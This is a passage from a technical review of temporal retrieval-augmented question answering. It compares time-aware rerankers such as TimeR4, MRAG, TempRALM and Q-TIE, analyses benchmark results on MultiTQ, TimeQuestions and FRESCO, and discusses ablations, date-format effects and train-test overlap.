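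Re3 then uses only the size of the gap, not its direction, so it treats a day earlier and a day later the same. The test doesn't penalize this because the correct passage for a stated year always has exactly that year. The TEMPS formula has the same limitation because it squares the distance between the two periods. With either method, Bayh's visit on 4 January and Straw's on 6 January are equally close to 5 January, and a later step has to check which came after it.

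## Reranking and filtering facts by time

The rewritten Iraq question contains the date 5 January 2016. TimeR4's reranker checks which visits came after it, using arithmetic instead of vectors.

### TimeR4's time score

Qian and colleagues give each retrieved fact a score that combines its similarity to the question with a time term:

score = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × time term

For a "before" question with the date *t*_q, the time term of a fact with the date *t* is

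1 − |*t*_q − *t*| / max(*t*_q − *t*) if *t* is earlier than *t*_q, and −100 otherwise

The maximum is the largest gap among the facts on the correct side of the date. A fact close to the date gets a time term near 1, and the most distant one gets 0. The paper gives only this "before" form, but an "after" form should mirror it. The table applies the mirrored form to the Iraq question, assuming that every visit has a similarity of 0.8.

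| Visitor | Date | Days after 5 January | Time term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Straw | 6 January | 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Obama | 7 January | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Obama | 9 January | 4 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Danish Ministry | 5 January | 0 | −100 | −59.68 |
| Evan Bayh | 4 January | −1 | −100 | −59.68 |

Straw correctly ranks first. The ministry's own visit is excluded because this question requires the gap to be greater than zero. The same requirement could exclude correct answers when facts are dated only by year, as with Bush and Obama.

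The −100 works as a filter because no topic match can make up for a wrong date. Similarity can't exceed 1, so a fact on the wrong side of the date scores at most −59.6, while a fact on the right side scores at least −0.4.

The date in the rewritten question is therefore decisive. If the rewriter had inserted 8 January, Straw's score would have dropped from 0.77 to −59.68, and only Obama's visit on 9 January would have passed. That visit would have scored just 0.32, because a lone surviving fact is also the most distant one and so gets a time term of 0. It would still have ranked first, putting the wrong visitor at the top of the list sent to the generator.

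Among the facts that pass the filter, the time term is always highest for the one nearest the date. This suits "first after" and "last before" questions but not "first before". If someone asks who was first to visit Iraq before 9 January, the answer in the example is Bayh, but his visit is the furthest from that date, so it scores 0.32, below the ministry (0.44), Straw (0.56) and Obama's earlier visit (0.68). MultiTQ's multi-step questions include After First and Before Last but not the opposite pairings, so testing on MultiTQ wouldn't reveal this problem.

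The time term is also sensitive to outliers, because its scale depends on the fact most distant in time. Suppose the search had also returned a visit to Iraq on 5 January 2017. The largest gap would grow from 4 days to 366, and the time terms for Straw and for Obama's earlier visit would both exceed 0.99. Straw's lead would shrink from 0.15 to less than 0.002, and Obama would overtake him with a similarity only 0.005 higher. A generator that reads the dates could still pick Straw if he ranked second, but the ranking would no longer help much.

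The paper is unclear about which facts the maximum covers. In the text, the gap is calculated for every fact in the graph, but the printed algorithm reranks only the retrieved ones. If the maximum covers the whole graph, which spans 11 years, a difference of a day or two would hardly ever affect the order. Anyone rebuilding the system should probably take the maximum over the retrieved facts, and might do better to sort the valid ones by date when the question contains "first" or "last".

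Adding the two scores can also rank a fact too high because of its date. In the example, any fact from 6 January with a similarity above 0.425 would outrank Obama's visit on 7 January, even if it had little to do with visiting Iraq.

### Multiplying topic and time in MRAG

MRAG, which Zhang and colleagues built to search text, multiplies the scores instead. A language model first splits the question into its main content and its time constraint. For "Who won the latest America's Next Top Model as of 2021?", the main content is who won the show and the constraint is "as of 2021". The system searches Wikipedia using only the main content, so passages can't rank highly just because they mention 2021.

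Each passage may contain several dates, most of them irrelevant. One passage about the show mentions that filming took place in 2017, which satisfies the constraint but doesn't help to answer the question. MRAG therefore splits the passages into sentences and scores each sentence separately. Splitting can also scatter a fact, leaving the winner's name in one sentence and the date in another, so a language model condenses each of the top five passages into one extra sentence. The score of a sentence is

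score = semantic score × time score

If the time score is close to zero, the product is too, however well the sentence matches the topic.

MRAG takes the time score from one of six curves, one for each combination of "first" or "last" with "before", "after" or "between". "As of 1981" counts as "last before 1981", and a sentence about 1970 gets a time score of about 0.9 on that curve. MRAG has a separate curve for "first before", whereas TimeR4's formula treats it like "last before". If a sentence contains several dates, MRAG uses the highest-scoring one. This is lenient, since a sentence that lists every year a team won a title will usually contain a suitable year.

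The generator then reads the full passages that contain the best sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on TempRAGEval, their set of questions with reworded time constraints. They compared it with an ordinary pipeline in which Contriever retrieves passages and Gemma reranks them. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

| Measure | TimeQA part | SituatedQA part |
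|---|---|---|
| Top passage contains a correct answer (reworded questions) | 46.7% → 58.6% | 54.7% → 61.3% |
| Exact match, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% → 49.2% | 60.0% → 65.8% |
| Exact match, Llama 3.1 70B | 54.4% → 58.0% | 67.0% → 69.2% |

On the TimeQA part, the 8B model scored 16.0% without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval added 28 points and MRAG another 5. The gains were smaller for the 70B model, which may be better at ignoring passages from the wrong time.

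Most of the improvement in ranking seems to come from the time score rather than from removing the date from the search. On the reworded SituatedQA questions, ranking passages by the main content alone put a correct answer first 55.3% of the time, only slightly more than Gemma's 54.7% with the full question. Adding the time score raised this to 61.3%.

The summaries sometimes introduce errors. One passage mentions that the Anaheim Ducks, an ice hockey team, won a playoff series in 2009, and the model summarized this as the Ducks winning the Stanley Cup that year. Their only title was in 2007. Such an error can move the wrong passage up the ranking, but the generator reads only the original passage.

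MRAG takes about 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 1.0 for reranking with Gemma. It also needs an explicit time constraint, so an implicit question like the one about Iraq would first need to be rewritten with a method like TimeR4's.

### Outdated passages in FRESCO

Most rerankers judge relevance by reading the question together with a passage or a list of passages, without scoring time separately. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 such rerankers on questions about the present, using old versions of Wikipedia pages as distractors.

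The queries are based on Wikidata facts that had changed since 2020, such as a footballer's club or a team's head coach, and the passages come from versions of the Wikipedia page from before and after the change. One query is for the most recent club of the footballer Jeredy Hilterman. His club is Arminia Bielefeld in the July 2025 version, Willem II in the August 2023 version, and NAC Breda in the March 2022 version. All three passages are on topic, and each was correct when it was written.

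The set has 7,316 queries. Half use words such as "most recent", and the other half imply the present only through their tense. For each query, the reranker has to find one correct passage among 50 distractors. Some distractors are outdated, while others come from the current version of the page but don't contain the answer. Every query and passage has a timestamp, so the rerankers had the information they needed. Three people checked 200 of the queries, and their majority choice matched the intended passage for 98.5% of them.

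Between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages that rerankers placed above the right one were outdated, depending on the model and the type of query. An and colleagues see this as a strong bias toward older passages that are rich in relevant detail. But the figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of all the wrong passages were outdated. An old page can supply many earlier versions, so that share could easily be high. If it were 90%, about 90% of the errors would be outdated passages even if the reranker made them at random.

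The ranking scores are better evidence of a problem. Mean average precision (MAP) is higher when a system places correct passages nearer the top. With only one correct passage per query, it is the average of 1 divided by that passage's rank, multiplied by 100. A system that always ranks the passage first scores 100, and one that always ranks it second scores 50. The best result on queries with words like "most recent" was 66.3, from Qwen3-Reranker-8B, an open model from 2025. The same model scored 58.5 on queries where only the tense implied the present, but several other rerankers did slightly better on those queries than on the ones with explicit words.

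GPT-4o placed the right passage in the top five for 98.9% of the "most recent" queries, but in first place for fewer than half. A generator that reads the top five passages would nearly always receive the right one, along with older passages that contradict it. Whether it then answers correctly depends on how well it compares the timestamps.

### Recency and relevance

The obvious remedy is to raise the scores of recent passages. TempRALM (2025) adds a recency score to the semantic score, which shrinks the further the passage's date is from the query's date. FreshPrompt, a 2024 method for writing answers, instead puts worked examples in the prompt. An and colleagues adapted it to show a reranker how to choose passages that suit the query's date.

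They tested these methods on FRESCO and, for facts that don't change, on Natural Questions, an older set of questions that people typed into Google. Each row in the table gives the MAP scores for a modified version of Qwen3-Reranker-8B.

| Method | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| FreshPrompt | 57.6 | 61.4 |
| MRAG's ranking | 78.4 | 59.2 |
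| Fine-tuning on single passages | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Instruction tuned for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instruction tuned for unchanging facts | 68.9 | 62.3 |

TempRALM gained 15 points on changing facts and lost 21 on unchanging ones. Its formula applies the recency score to every query, even when the answer doesn't depend on time. For example, it would rank a 2012 passage about who wrote *Hamlet* below an equally good one from 2024.

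This test is particularly hard on TempRALM because An and colleagues gave the Natural Questions passages random timestamps, which made the recency score pure noise. In a real collection, newer passages might be slightly more accurate or complete, so the loss would probably be smaller. But a system that receives both kinds of question clearly shouldn't apply the same recency bonus to all of them.

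MRAG gained as much on changing facts and lost less than two points on other facts, probably because it checks the question for a time constraint before scoring the dates.

The tuned instructions did about as well, and they require no change to the reranker. Qwen3-Reranker-8B takes a short instruction with each query, which by default is to retrieve relevant passages that answer it. Over ten rounds, An and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to analyze the reranker's mistakes, propose better instructions, and combine those that worked on different kinds of question. The version that did best on changing facts asks for the latest data available at the query's timestamp and for outdated information to be filtered out. It is a little surprising that the reranker needed such an explicit instruction, which produced a gain of 17 points.

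Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the score on changing facts by 14 points, with no loss on unchanging ones. FreshPrompt's results depend on the reranker. With a much weaker one based on Llama 3.2 3B, FreshPrompt raised the score on changing facts from 15.5 to 21.4, a larger gain than either TempRALM or MRAG achieved.

FRESCO covers only questions about the present, so it doesn't test time constraints such as "before" or "after". A bonus for recent passages can do far more damage on questions with those constraints.

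### Learning the time range with Q-TIE

*Q-TIE* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested three rerankers on questions about the past, using the time-scoring parts of TempRALM, MRAG and TimeR4. Each reranked the results of the same search, which isolated the reranking from the rest of each system.

TimeR4 and MRAG use predefined rules for each type of time constraint, and a question worded in an unexpected way may not match any of them. Q-TIE, a reranker published in September 2026, instead uses a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned to turn a question into a start month and an end month. For example, "before 2019" has no start and ends in January 2019. The training data came from 2,300 questions, most of them from TDBench. On held-out questions, the model got the start right 95.7% of the time and the end 93.0%. Gemma 3 27B, a model 45 times the size, got 85.6% and 87.9% with a few examples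 in its prompt.

Q-TIE then gives each document a time score that is highest inside the range and falls off smoothly outside it. The final score is

score = semantic score + λ × log(time score)

where λ sets the weight of time. Adding a logarithm has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. As the time score approaches zero, its logarithm becomes a large negative number, so a strong match of topic can't rescue a document from the wrong decade. When Kim and colleagues replaced this with an ordinary weighted sum, the best share of questions with a relevant document in first place fell from 62.9% to 49.2%.

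The next table shows that share on two test sets, using JinaAI, an off-the-shelf encoder, for the search. The Nobel set has 989 documents about prizewinners. Its simple questions use "in" or "between" with a year, and its complex ones use wording like "three years before 2020". For TempRAGEval, "simple" means that the year in the question also appears in the document.

| Reranker | Nobel, simple | Nobel, complex | TempRAGEval, simple | TempRAGEval, complex |
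|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 15.9% | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| TempRALM | 0.7% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 34.1% |
| MRAG | 66.9% | 18.0% | 63.7% | 32.9% |
| TimeR4 | 38.5% | 21.4% | 65.6% | 57.7% |
| Q-TIE | 78.8% | 46.9% | 93.9% | 84.1% |

TempRALM almost never ranked the right document first on the simple Nobel questions. A question about who won the Peace Prize in 1926 calls for that year's winner, not a recent one.

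TimeR4's reranker did not change results for the simple Nobel questions on any measure in the paper, apparently because its rules didn't apply to "in" or "between". It improved results on the complex Nobel questions and slightly worsened them on the complex TempRAGEval questions. Results also varied with the wording of the question. With Contriever as the retriever, TimeR4's reranker got 71.7% of the "by" questions right, compared with 60.9% for a retriever specially trained on dates.

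In Kim and colleagues' comparison, MRAG roughly halved the share of correct first results on the complex TempRAGEval questions, although Zhang and colleagues had reported that it improved the ranking on the same test set. The most likely explanation is that MRAG's time score depends on steps that Kim and colleagues left out, such as searching without the date and splitting passages into sentences. Their comparison shows how the scoring rules perform alone, not how the complete systems would compare.

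The comparison also favors Q-TIE because Kim and colleagues supplied clean dates for the documents. When they replaced these with dates that a simple program extracted from the text, Q-TIE's scores fell from 93.9% to 80.2% on the simple questions and from 84.1% to 65.5% on the complex ones. MRAG's scores didn't change, which suggests that it had been taking dates from the text all along. Q-TIE was still the best reranker in the test, but its lead over no reranking on the complex questions shrank from 24 points to 5.

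Kim and colleagues describe two ways Q-TIE fails, the first of which is misreading the time range in a question. For "Which economist was awarded the Nobel Prize four years prior to 2016?", the model gave December 2011 to January 2012 instead of all of 2012. The right document lost first place but stayed in the top three because the time score falls gradually. TimeR4's −100 would have penalized a slightly wrong date more heavily.

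The other failure came from the retriever's semantic score. For a question about the last eruption of Mount Etna as of 2020, Q-TIE found the correct time range, but Contriever gave the right document a low semantic score, and the time score couldn't make up for it. With JinaAI's semantic scores, the same document ranked first. Because the two scores are multiplied, a low value for either can push a good document down the ranking.

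A gradual score also has a drawback, because a document dated just inside the range scores only slightly higher than one just outside it. Q-TIE also works in whole months, so it can't distinguish 4 January from 6 January, and a start and end month can't express "first". On the Iraq question, it would have no way to rank Straw above Bayh. According to the paper, news and finance may need daily dates.

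Better ranking improved the final answers more modestly. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, accuracy on TempRAGEval was 45.1% with Q-TIE and 39.0% with JinaAI alone. Qwen3-4B, a general reranker with no special handling of time, reached 49.8%. The paper describes Q-TIE as matching this model, although Q-TIE's accuracy was 4.7 points lower. Q-TIE was about 19 times faster (155 seconds against 2,924).

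Q-TIE can't interpret an implicit question by itself, so Kim and colleagues also tried it with TimeR4's rewriting on 9,000 of MultiTQ's multi-step questions. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Pipeline | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Search, then rerank without Q-TIE | 48.1% |
| Search, then Q-TIE | 38.4% |
| Search, rewrite, search again, then Q-TIE | 51.3% |

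Without rewriting, Q-TIE made the answers worse, presumably because the model had no date to find and produced a poor range anyway. With rewriting, the pipeline did best, but the paper has no result for rewriting followed by TimeR4's own reranker. The three-point gain over the first row may therefore come entirely from the rewriting.

Q-TIE did little harm on questions with no time constraint. In a test on old American newspapers, the share of these questions with a relevant document ranked first fell from 61.5% to 60.1%. TempRALM's much larger loss on unchanging facts came from a different test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, adding a time score evidently doesn't have to make ordinary search much worse.

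### Facts lost before reranking

A search by meaning may leave out the right item before any date check. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, measured this on 4,500 public records of software vulnerabilities. Five queries asked for the latest vulnerabilities of a certain kind, and Grofsky checked where the newest relevant record ranked. The time-aware score weighted similarity at 0.3 and recency at 0.7, with the recency part halving every 14 days.

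| Kind of vulnerability | Rank by similarity alone | Rank with recency included |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 50 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 90 | 2 |
| Buffer overflow | 85 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 439 | 25 |
| Privilege escalation | 2,173 | 104 |

Only one of the five records was among the 50 most similar, and it ranked near the bottom of them. A system that took the top 50 and then sorted them by date could have found the newest record for at most one query. Scoring all 4,500 records for both similarity and recency put the newest record in the top ten for three queries.

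This is a very small test, and Grofsky chose the best weights after trying several on the same five queries. A program also judged relevance by keywords, so a record counted as relevant to "privilege escalation" if it contained the phrase. A user who wants the latest vulnerabilities might also be satisfied with any recent ones. But the loss has a general cause, which is that being the newest doesn't make a record's wording closer to the query.

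Here too, favoring recency reduced the share of the top ten results that were on topic, from 84% with similarity alone to 68% with the weights in the table.

MRAG loses some passages in a similar way. To save time, it uses keywords to cut about 500 sentences to 200 before it calculates any time scores. On the reworded SituatedQA questions, this lowered the share with a correct answer in the top 20 passages from 95.5% to 91.6%. Time scoring then raised it to 94.2%. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss acceptable. It probably is for a generator that reads only five passages, since the final ranking was much better at the top.

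The risk may be greater for TimeR4, which works with 15 retrieved facts. In SCoP's tests, hundreds of facts could match a MultiTQ question before any date filter was applied. If TimeR4's second search has a similar number of matches, it has to get the right fact into the list of 15 using an encoder that is unreliable about "before" and "after". The reranker's arithmetic is exact, but it can't recover a fact that is missing from that list.

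Every fact in a temporal knowledge graph has a date, so one fix is to have ordinary code discard the facts on the wrong side of 5 January first, then rank the rest by similarity. For "after" questions about an early date, this would remove few facts, and the system would still have to sort by date to find the first one. It also wouldn't help if the rewriter supplied a wrong date, since a filter set to 8 January removes Straw's visit whether it runs before or after the search.

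## What experiments show about the full pipeline

Qian and colleagues tested all four stages of TimeR4 together on MultiTQ and TimeQuestions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as the generator on each dataset's training questions and the facts the pipeline retrieved for them. They used only a fifth of MultiTQ's training questions because the dataset is so large.

### TimeR4's scores

The table compares TimeR4's Hits@1 with the best earlier score for each kind of question.

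| Test set | Questions | TimeR4 | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTQ | All | 72.8% | 38.0% (ARI) |
| MultiTQ | Single-step | 88.7% | 68.0% (ARI) |
| MultiTQ | Multi-step | 33.5% | 21.0% (ARI) |
| TimeQuestions | All | 78.1% | 60.5% (TwiRGCN) |
| TimeQuestions | Explicit | 82.3% | 60.2% (TwiRGCN) |
| TimeQuestions | Implicit | 73.0% | 61.1% (GenTKGQA) |
| TimeQuestions | Answer is a date | 83.0% | 64.2% (EXAQT) |
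| TimeQuestions | Ordinal | 64.9% | 57.8% (GenTKGQA) |

ARI is a 2023 method built on ChatGPT, while TwiRGCN and EXAQT are graph neural networks.

TimeR4 beat every earlier system in the comparison, but it still got two out of three multi-step questions wrong. Multi-step questions make up 29% of MultiTQ's test set and account for about 70% of TimeR4's errors. TimeR4 is weakest on this kind of question, which includes the Iraq example that Qian and colleagues used to explain why the pipeline was needed.

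The TimeR4 paper reports relative gains of 47.8% on MultiTQ and 22.5% on TimeQuestions. Both figures are the improvement divided by the new score, as in (72.8 − 38.0) / 72.8 = 47.8%. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives about 92% and 29%, so the reported figures understate the improvement.

The MultiTQ comparison has another problem, because ARI's scores are inconsistent. With MultiTQ's mix of questions, 68.0% on single-step and 21.0% on multi-step questions would give about 54% overall, not the reported 38.0%. *MemoTime* swaps the two scores, which would give about 35%. If 54% is right, TimeR4's relative gain over ARI is only about a third.

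At least one other baseline contains an error. Qian and colleagues list the older system CronKGQA at 13.4% on both single-step and multi-step questions but 27.9% overall, which is impossible because the overall score can't be higher than both of its parts. *TKG-Thinker* gives CronKGQA's single-step score as 33.7%.

### Removing one stage at a time

To see what each stage contributes, Qian and colleagues removed or replaced them one by one.

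| Version | MultiTQ | TimeQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8% | 78.1% |
| Entity linking in place of the first search | 41.0% | 54.3% |
| No rewriting | 61.1% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary encoder in the second search | 70.3% | 77.3% |
| No reranking | 63.0% | 77.9% |

On MultiTQ, removing rewriting lowers the score by 11.7 points, and removing reranking lowers it by 9.7. The specially trained encoder adds only 2.4 points.

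The losses from removing the rewriter and from removing the reranker probably overlap. Removing the rewriter should also disable the reranker for implicit questions, because they then have no date for it to use. The paper doesn't test a version with both stages removed, which would show how much they contribute together.

Removing rewriting lost about 6,400 correct answers, but the full system had answered only about 5,300 multi-step questions correctly, so at least 1,100 of the lost answers were to single-step questions. Some of those questions may also refer to an anchor event. Or the generator may have been trained on rewritten questions and performed poorly on the originals. Qian and colleagues don't say whether they retrained it for each version.

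The largest drop came from the first search, but this comparison is unfair because, without an entity-linking tool for ICEWS, the researchers had to substitute a general program that recognizes names. They describe the resulting loss as 13.2%, but their table shows 31.7 points. The substitute did much worse than leaving out rewriting altogether. It may have led the rewriter to wrong dates, which Wallat and colleagues found can do more harm than having no date. It may also have affected the second search, in which case bad dates don't explain the whole drop.

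Qian and colleagues also checked how often the retrieved facts contained the answer. On multi-step questions, the second search found it about 54% of the time, while the system answered 33.5% correctly. So for nearly half of these questions, the generator probably never received the answer. For roughly another fifth, it received the answer but still responded incorrectly.

The paper credits the trained encoder with finding many of these answers, because the first search found the answer to 15% of After First questions and the second found 53%. But the first search presumably used the original question and the second used the rewritten one, so the comparison also includes the benefit of adding a date. The ablation is a better test of the encoder, and it showed a small gain.

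### Why TimeQuestions hardly changed

On TimeQuestions, removing any one of rewriting, reranking or the trained encoder lowered the score by less than one point. Without reranking, the system answered about 6 fewer of the 3,237 questions correctly, a difference too small to show that reranking helped.

Qian and colleagues suggest that MultiTQ is harder because it is larger and covers a wider range of time, whereas the first search can often find the relevant facts for TimeQuestions. Size is a plausible reason, but the claim about time conflicts with a later paper from the same group. *Plan of Knowledge* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that TimeQuestions spans more than 1,600 years, compared with 11 for MultiTQ. Qian and colleagues may have meant the number of distinct dates, which is higher in MultiTQ because it records the day and TimeQuestions records only the year.

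A simpler explanation for rewriting's small effect on the overall score is that few questions needed it. If all 29 answers lost without rewriting were among the 292 implicit questions, accuracy on those questions fell by 10 points.

*Plan of Knowledge* does break its results down by question type. Its system, PoK, uses GPT-4o to plan a series of smaller steps, usually starting with finding the anchor event's date. It keeps TimeR4's reranking formula and again uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as the generator.

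| Version of PoK | MultiTQ, single-step | MultiTQ, multi-step | TimeQuestions, all | TimeQuestions, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.9% | 40.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| No plan | 91.1% | 22.2% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| No reranking | 87.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% | 57.3% |
| Retrieved facts in random order | 92.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% | 70.6% |

Without reranking, the score on implicit questions fell by 28 points, but the overall score fell by only 3.5. An overall score can therefore hide a large effect on the questions that matter most here.

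This doesn't fully explain TimeR4's result. Six questions are only 2% of the implicit ones, so unless other implicit questions improved when the reranker was removed, it did almost nothing for implicit questions. PoK uses a different encoder and gives time a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6, but it isn't obvious why these changes would make such a difference.

In the last row, the generator received the same facts in random order instead of date order, and its accuracy fell by 7 points on multi-step questions and 15 on implicit ones. Some of the drop may be because the generator was trained only on sorted facts. Still, sorting takes little computation, so the result is useful for anyone building such a system. It also fits the earlier evidence that language models are sensitive to the order in which events are presented.

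### The pipeline without fine-tuning

TimeR4's main scores reflect both the pipeline and a generator trained for the test. Qian and colleagues also tested each without the other, so their effects can be separated.

| Llama 2 7B | MultiTQ, all | Single-step | Multi-step | TimeQuestions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 18.5% | 22.0% | 10.1% | 27.1% |
| Question only, fine-tuned | 33.9% | 38.4% | 22.7% | 45.8% |
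| With the pipeline | 39.1% | 44.2% | 26.6% | 59.3% |
| With the pipeline, fine-tuned | 72.8% | 88.7% | 33.5% | 78.1% |

(The paper gives the first TimeQuestions score as 27.1% in one table and 28.9% in another. The lower figure matches its breakdown by question type.)

Adding TimeR4's four stages to a frozen Llama 2 raised its score by about 21 points on MultiTQ and 32 on TimeQuestions. Its MultiTQ score was then 39.1%, almost 34 points below TimeR4's headline result.

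Unexpectedly, among the fine-tuned versions, the pipeline added 50 points on single-step questions and only 11 on multi-step ones. Many single-step questions state their own date, so answering them depends more on finding the right facts than on rewriting. Much of the pipeline's benefit may therefore come from ordinary retrieval.

ChatGPT, also without fine-tuning, gave mixed results on TimeQuestions:

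| Questions | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.9% | 64.8% |
| Explicit | 43.3% | 66.0% |
| Implicit | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| Answer is a date | 46.5% | 77.6% |
| Ordinal | 48.1% | 45.5% |

The gain on implicit questions was 1.8 points, or about five questions. This is a poor result for a method whose main purpose is to handle implicit questions. Ordinal questions, such as which Twilight book came third, got slightly worse. (A second table puts ChatGPT's own ordinal score at 42.1%, which would make this a small gain, but only 48.1% fits the overall score.)

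ChatGPT may already have learned many of these answers from Wikidata. Frozen Llama 2 started with a lower score and improved more, rising from 32.5% to 51.5% on the implicit questions. Both models finished with almost the same score.

On MultiTQ, the paper reports an overall score of 41.4% for ChatGPT with the pipeline, which can't be right. The same row lists 56.1% for questions whose answer is a person, country or organization and 57.1% for those whose answer is a date. Every question is one of these two kinds, so the overall score must lie between those figures. The single-step and multi-step scores (58.5% and 41.2%) would give about 53%, which is outside that range, so at least one other number in the row must also be wrong. ChatGPT's true score was probably in the low to middle fifties, well above frozen Llama 2 and well below the fine-tuned version.

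### What fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning teaches a model, among other things, how to write a date. About 29% of MultiTQ's questions ask for a date, and the reference answers look like "2012-05". Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score on those questions from 44.2% to 94.5% when the model had the pipeline's facts.

Results with frozen generators in *Plan of Knowledge* (PoK) suggest that format accounts for most of the difference for a stronger model. The table shows scores on MultiTQ with PoK's facts.

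| Generator | All | Multi-step | Answer is not a date | Answer is a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, frozen | 58.4% | 39.5% | 60.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, frozen | 63.1% | 36.6% | 66.4% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o, frozen | 66.0% | 39.6% | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 40.9% | 69.6% | 96.2% |

GPT-4o came within about two points of the fine-tuned model on answers other than dates, and nearly matched it on multi-step questions. Almost the whole gap came from date answers. Qian and colleagues say that GPT-4o often gave the right month in the wrong format. If so, specifying the date format in the prompt might close much of the gap.

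(The paper's scores for GPT-4o without retrieval are identical to the older ChatGPT scores from the TimeR4 paper. They can't be used to work out how much PoK helped GPT-4o.)

Fine-tuning may have held TimeR4 back on multi-step questions, where it scored 33.5% and frozen ChatGPT scored 41.2%. Qian and colleagues attribute this gap to ChatGPT's tendency to list several answers. The training mix is another possible cause, because nearly three quarters of MultiTQ's training questions are single-step. In *Temp-R1*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a "shortcut trap" in which a model trained on mostly easy questions never learns the harder steps. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.0% on single-step questions and 14.3% on multi-step ones when trained on the full mix from the start, compared with 88.8% and 55.0% when trained first on only multi-step questions. They used reinforcement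 learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so the comparison with TimeR4's simpler training is loose.

### Overlap between training and test questions

Date formats can't explain why fine-tuning helps on TimeQuestions, which uses only years. In October 2026, *TCC-RAG* reported another possible cause, a partial overlap between the training and test questions. A generator fine-tuned on the training set could have learned some of the test answers directly.

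The paper on TCC-RAG, a competing system, therefore reran TimeR4 on TimeQuestions with a frozen generator, DeepSeek V3.1. The table compares the new results with the original ones.

| Questions | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Llama 2, frozen | ChatGPT, frozen | DeepSeek V3.1, frozen (re-run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.1% | 59.3% | 64.8% | 61.7% |
| Explicit | 82.3% | 57.4% | 66.0% | 60.9% |
| Implicit | 73.0% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 51.2% |
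| Answer is a date | 83.0% | 73.4% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| Ordinal | 64.9% | 41.0% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The re-run of TimeR4 is fairly believable because its scores fall between the two sets of frozen results that Qian and colleagues published, except on implicit questions, where they are slightly below both. Still, competitors have an interest in a low score for TimeR4, and they could easily make small mistakes in setting up someone else's system.

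The choice of frozen model made little difference. All three frozen models got between 51% and 53% of the implicit questions right, even though DeepSeek V3.1 is far more capable than Llama 2 7B. PoK's frozen generators did only a little better, at 53% to 58%. If weak reasoning were the problem, the stronger models should have done better, so the limit seems to be the retrieved facts, perhaps because the search misses the anchor event or the rewriter picks the wrong date.

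The fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 73.0% with the same pipeline. It may have memorized answers from the overlapping questions. It may also have learned legitimate patterns from the training questions, such as which of several acceptable answers is usually marked correct in the test set. The drop from 78.1% to 61.7% doesn't separate these explanations, because switching to a frozen generator removes all the effects of fine-tuning along with any leakage. *TCC-RAG* doesn't report how many questions overlap.

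Freezing the generator may not remove all leakage from training questions to test questions, because TimeR4's encoder also trains on pairs of questions and correct facts, and the re-run replaced only the language models. A cleaner test would be to delete the overlapping training questions, fine-tune again, and compare the scores. Scoring the original model separately on test questions with and without a near-duplicate in the training set would also work, without any new training.

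Training and test questions in TimeQuestions could overlap, because the dataset combines eight older sets. *Complex Temporal Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2021), which introduced the dataset, describes a 60:20:20 split into training, development and test questions. If two of the older sets contained versions of the same question, one could be in the training set and the other in the test set.

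Such overlap is common in question answering. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions annotators checked in well-known datasets had a duplicate in the training data. To avoid this, Saxena and colleagues kept rewordings of training questions out of the CronQuestions test set and made sure that the training and test questions had no entities in common. If a training question mentions Obama, for example, no test question does. CronQuestions is therefore the safer dataset with respect to overlap, though it has other shortcuts.

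Nobody seems to have published a similar check for MultiTQ. Piryani and colleagues note that most temporal test sets also lack a systematic check for overlap with language models' pretraining text, which would affect frozen models too.

Differences in the amount of training data also complicate comparisons. PoK's paper lists all 9,708 training questions in TimeQuestions, compared with 6,970 for TimeR4. Some of PoK's five-point lead over TimeR4 may therefore come from the extra data, particularly if more training questions also mean more overlap.

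### What Hits@1 measures

None of these scores is a rate of temporal hallucination, because Hits@1 treats all misses alike.

The best indirect evidence is the reranking result on MultiTQ. After similarity scoring, TimeR4's reranker uses only dates, and with it the system answered about 5,300 more questions correctly. Many of the wrong answers it corrected were probably true at another time. But the reranker could also have helped by removing distracting facts, so the number of wrong-time answers it prevented is unknown.

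Researchers could measure this on MultiTQ, because the graph contains every event the questions ask about. For each wrong answer, a program could search the graph for a fact that fits everything in the question except its time constraint. On the Iraq question, Evan Bayh's visit would match, so that error would count as a temporal hallucination. Qian and colleagues don't report this breakdown.

A response can also be scored as correct when it includes wrong-time answers alongside the right one. TimeR4 prompts the generator to list all possible answers. One test question was who was the first to express a wish to visit Cambodia after the Japanese politician Okada Katsuya. Given the pipeline's facts, ChatGPT listed South Korea, Thailand and the South Korean foreign ministry, but only the last is the reference answer.

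Strictly, Hits@1 counts this as a miss because the first answer is wrong. But Qian and colleagues say such lists can raise ChatGPT's score, so their scoring apparently accepts the right answer anywhere in the list. A user who asked for the first person or body to do something would get three names, two of them wrong, and the response would count as correct. ChatGPT's lead over the fine-tuned model on multi-step questions therefore doesn't mean it made fewer temporal errors.

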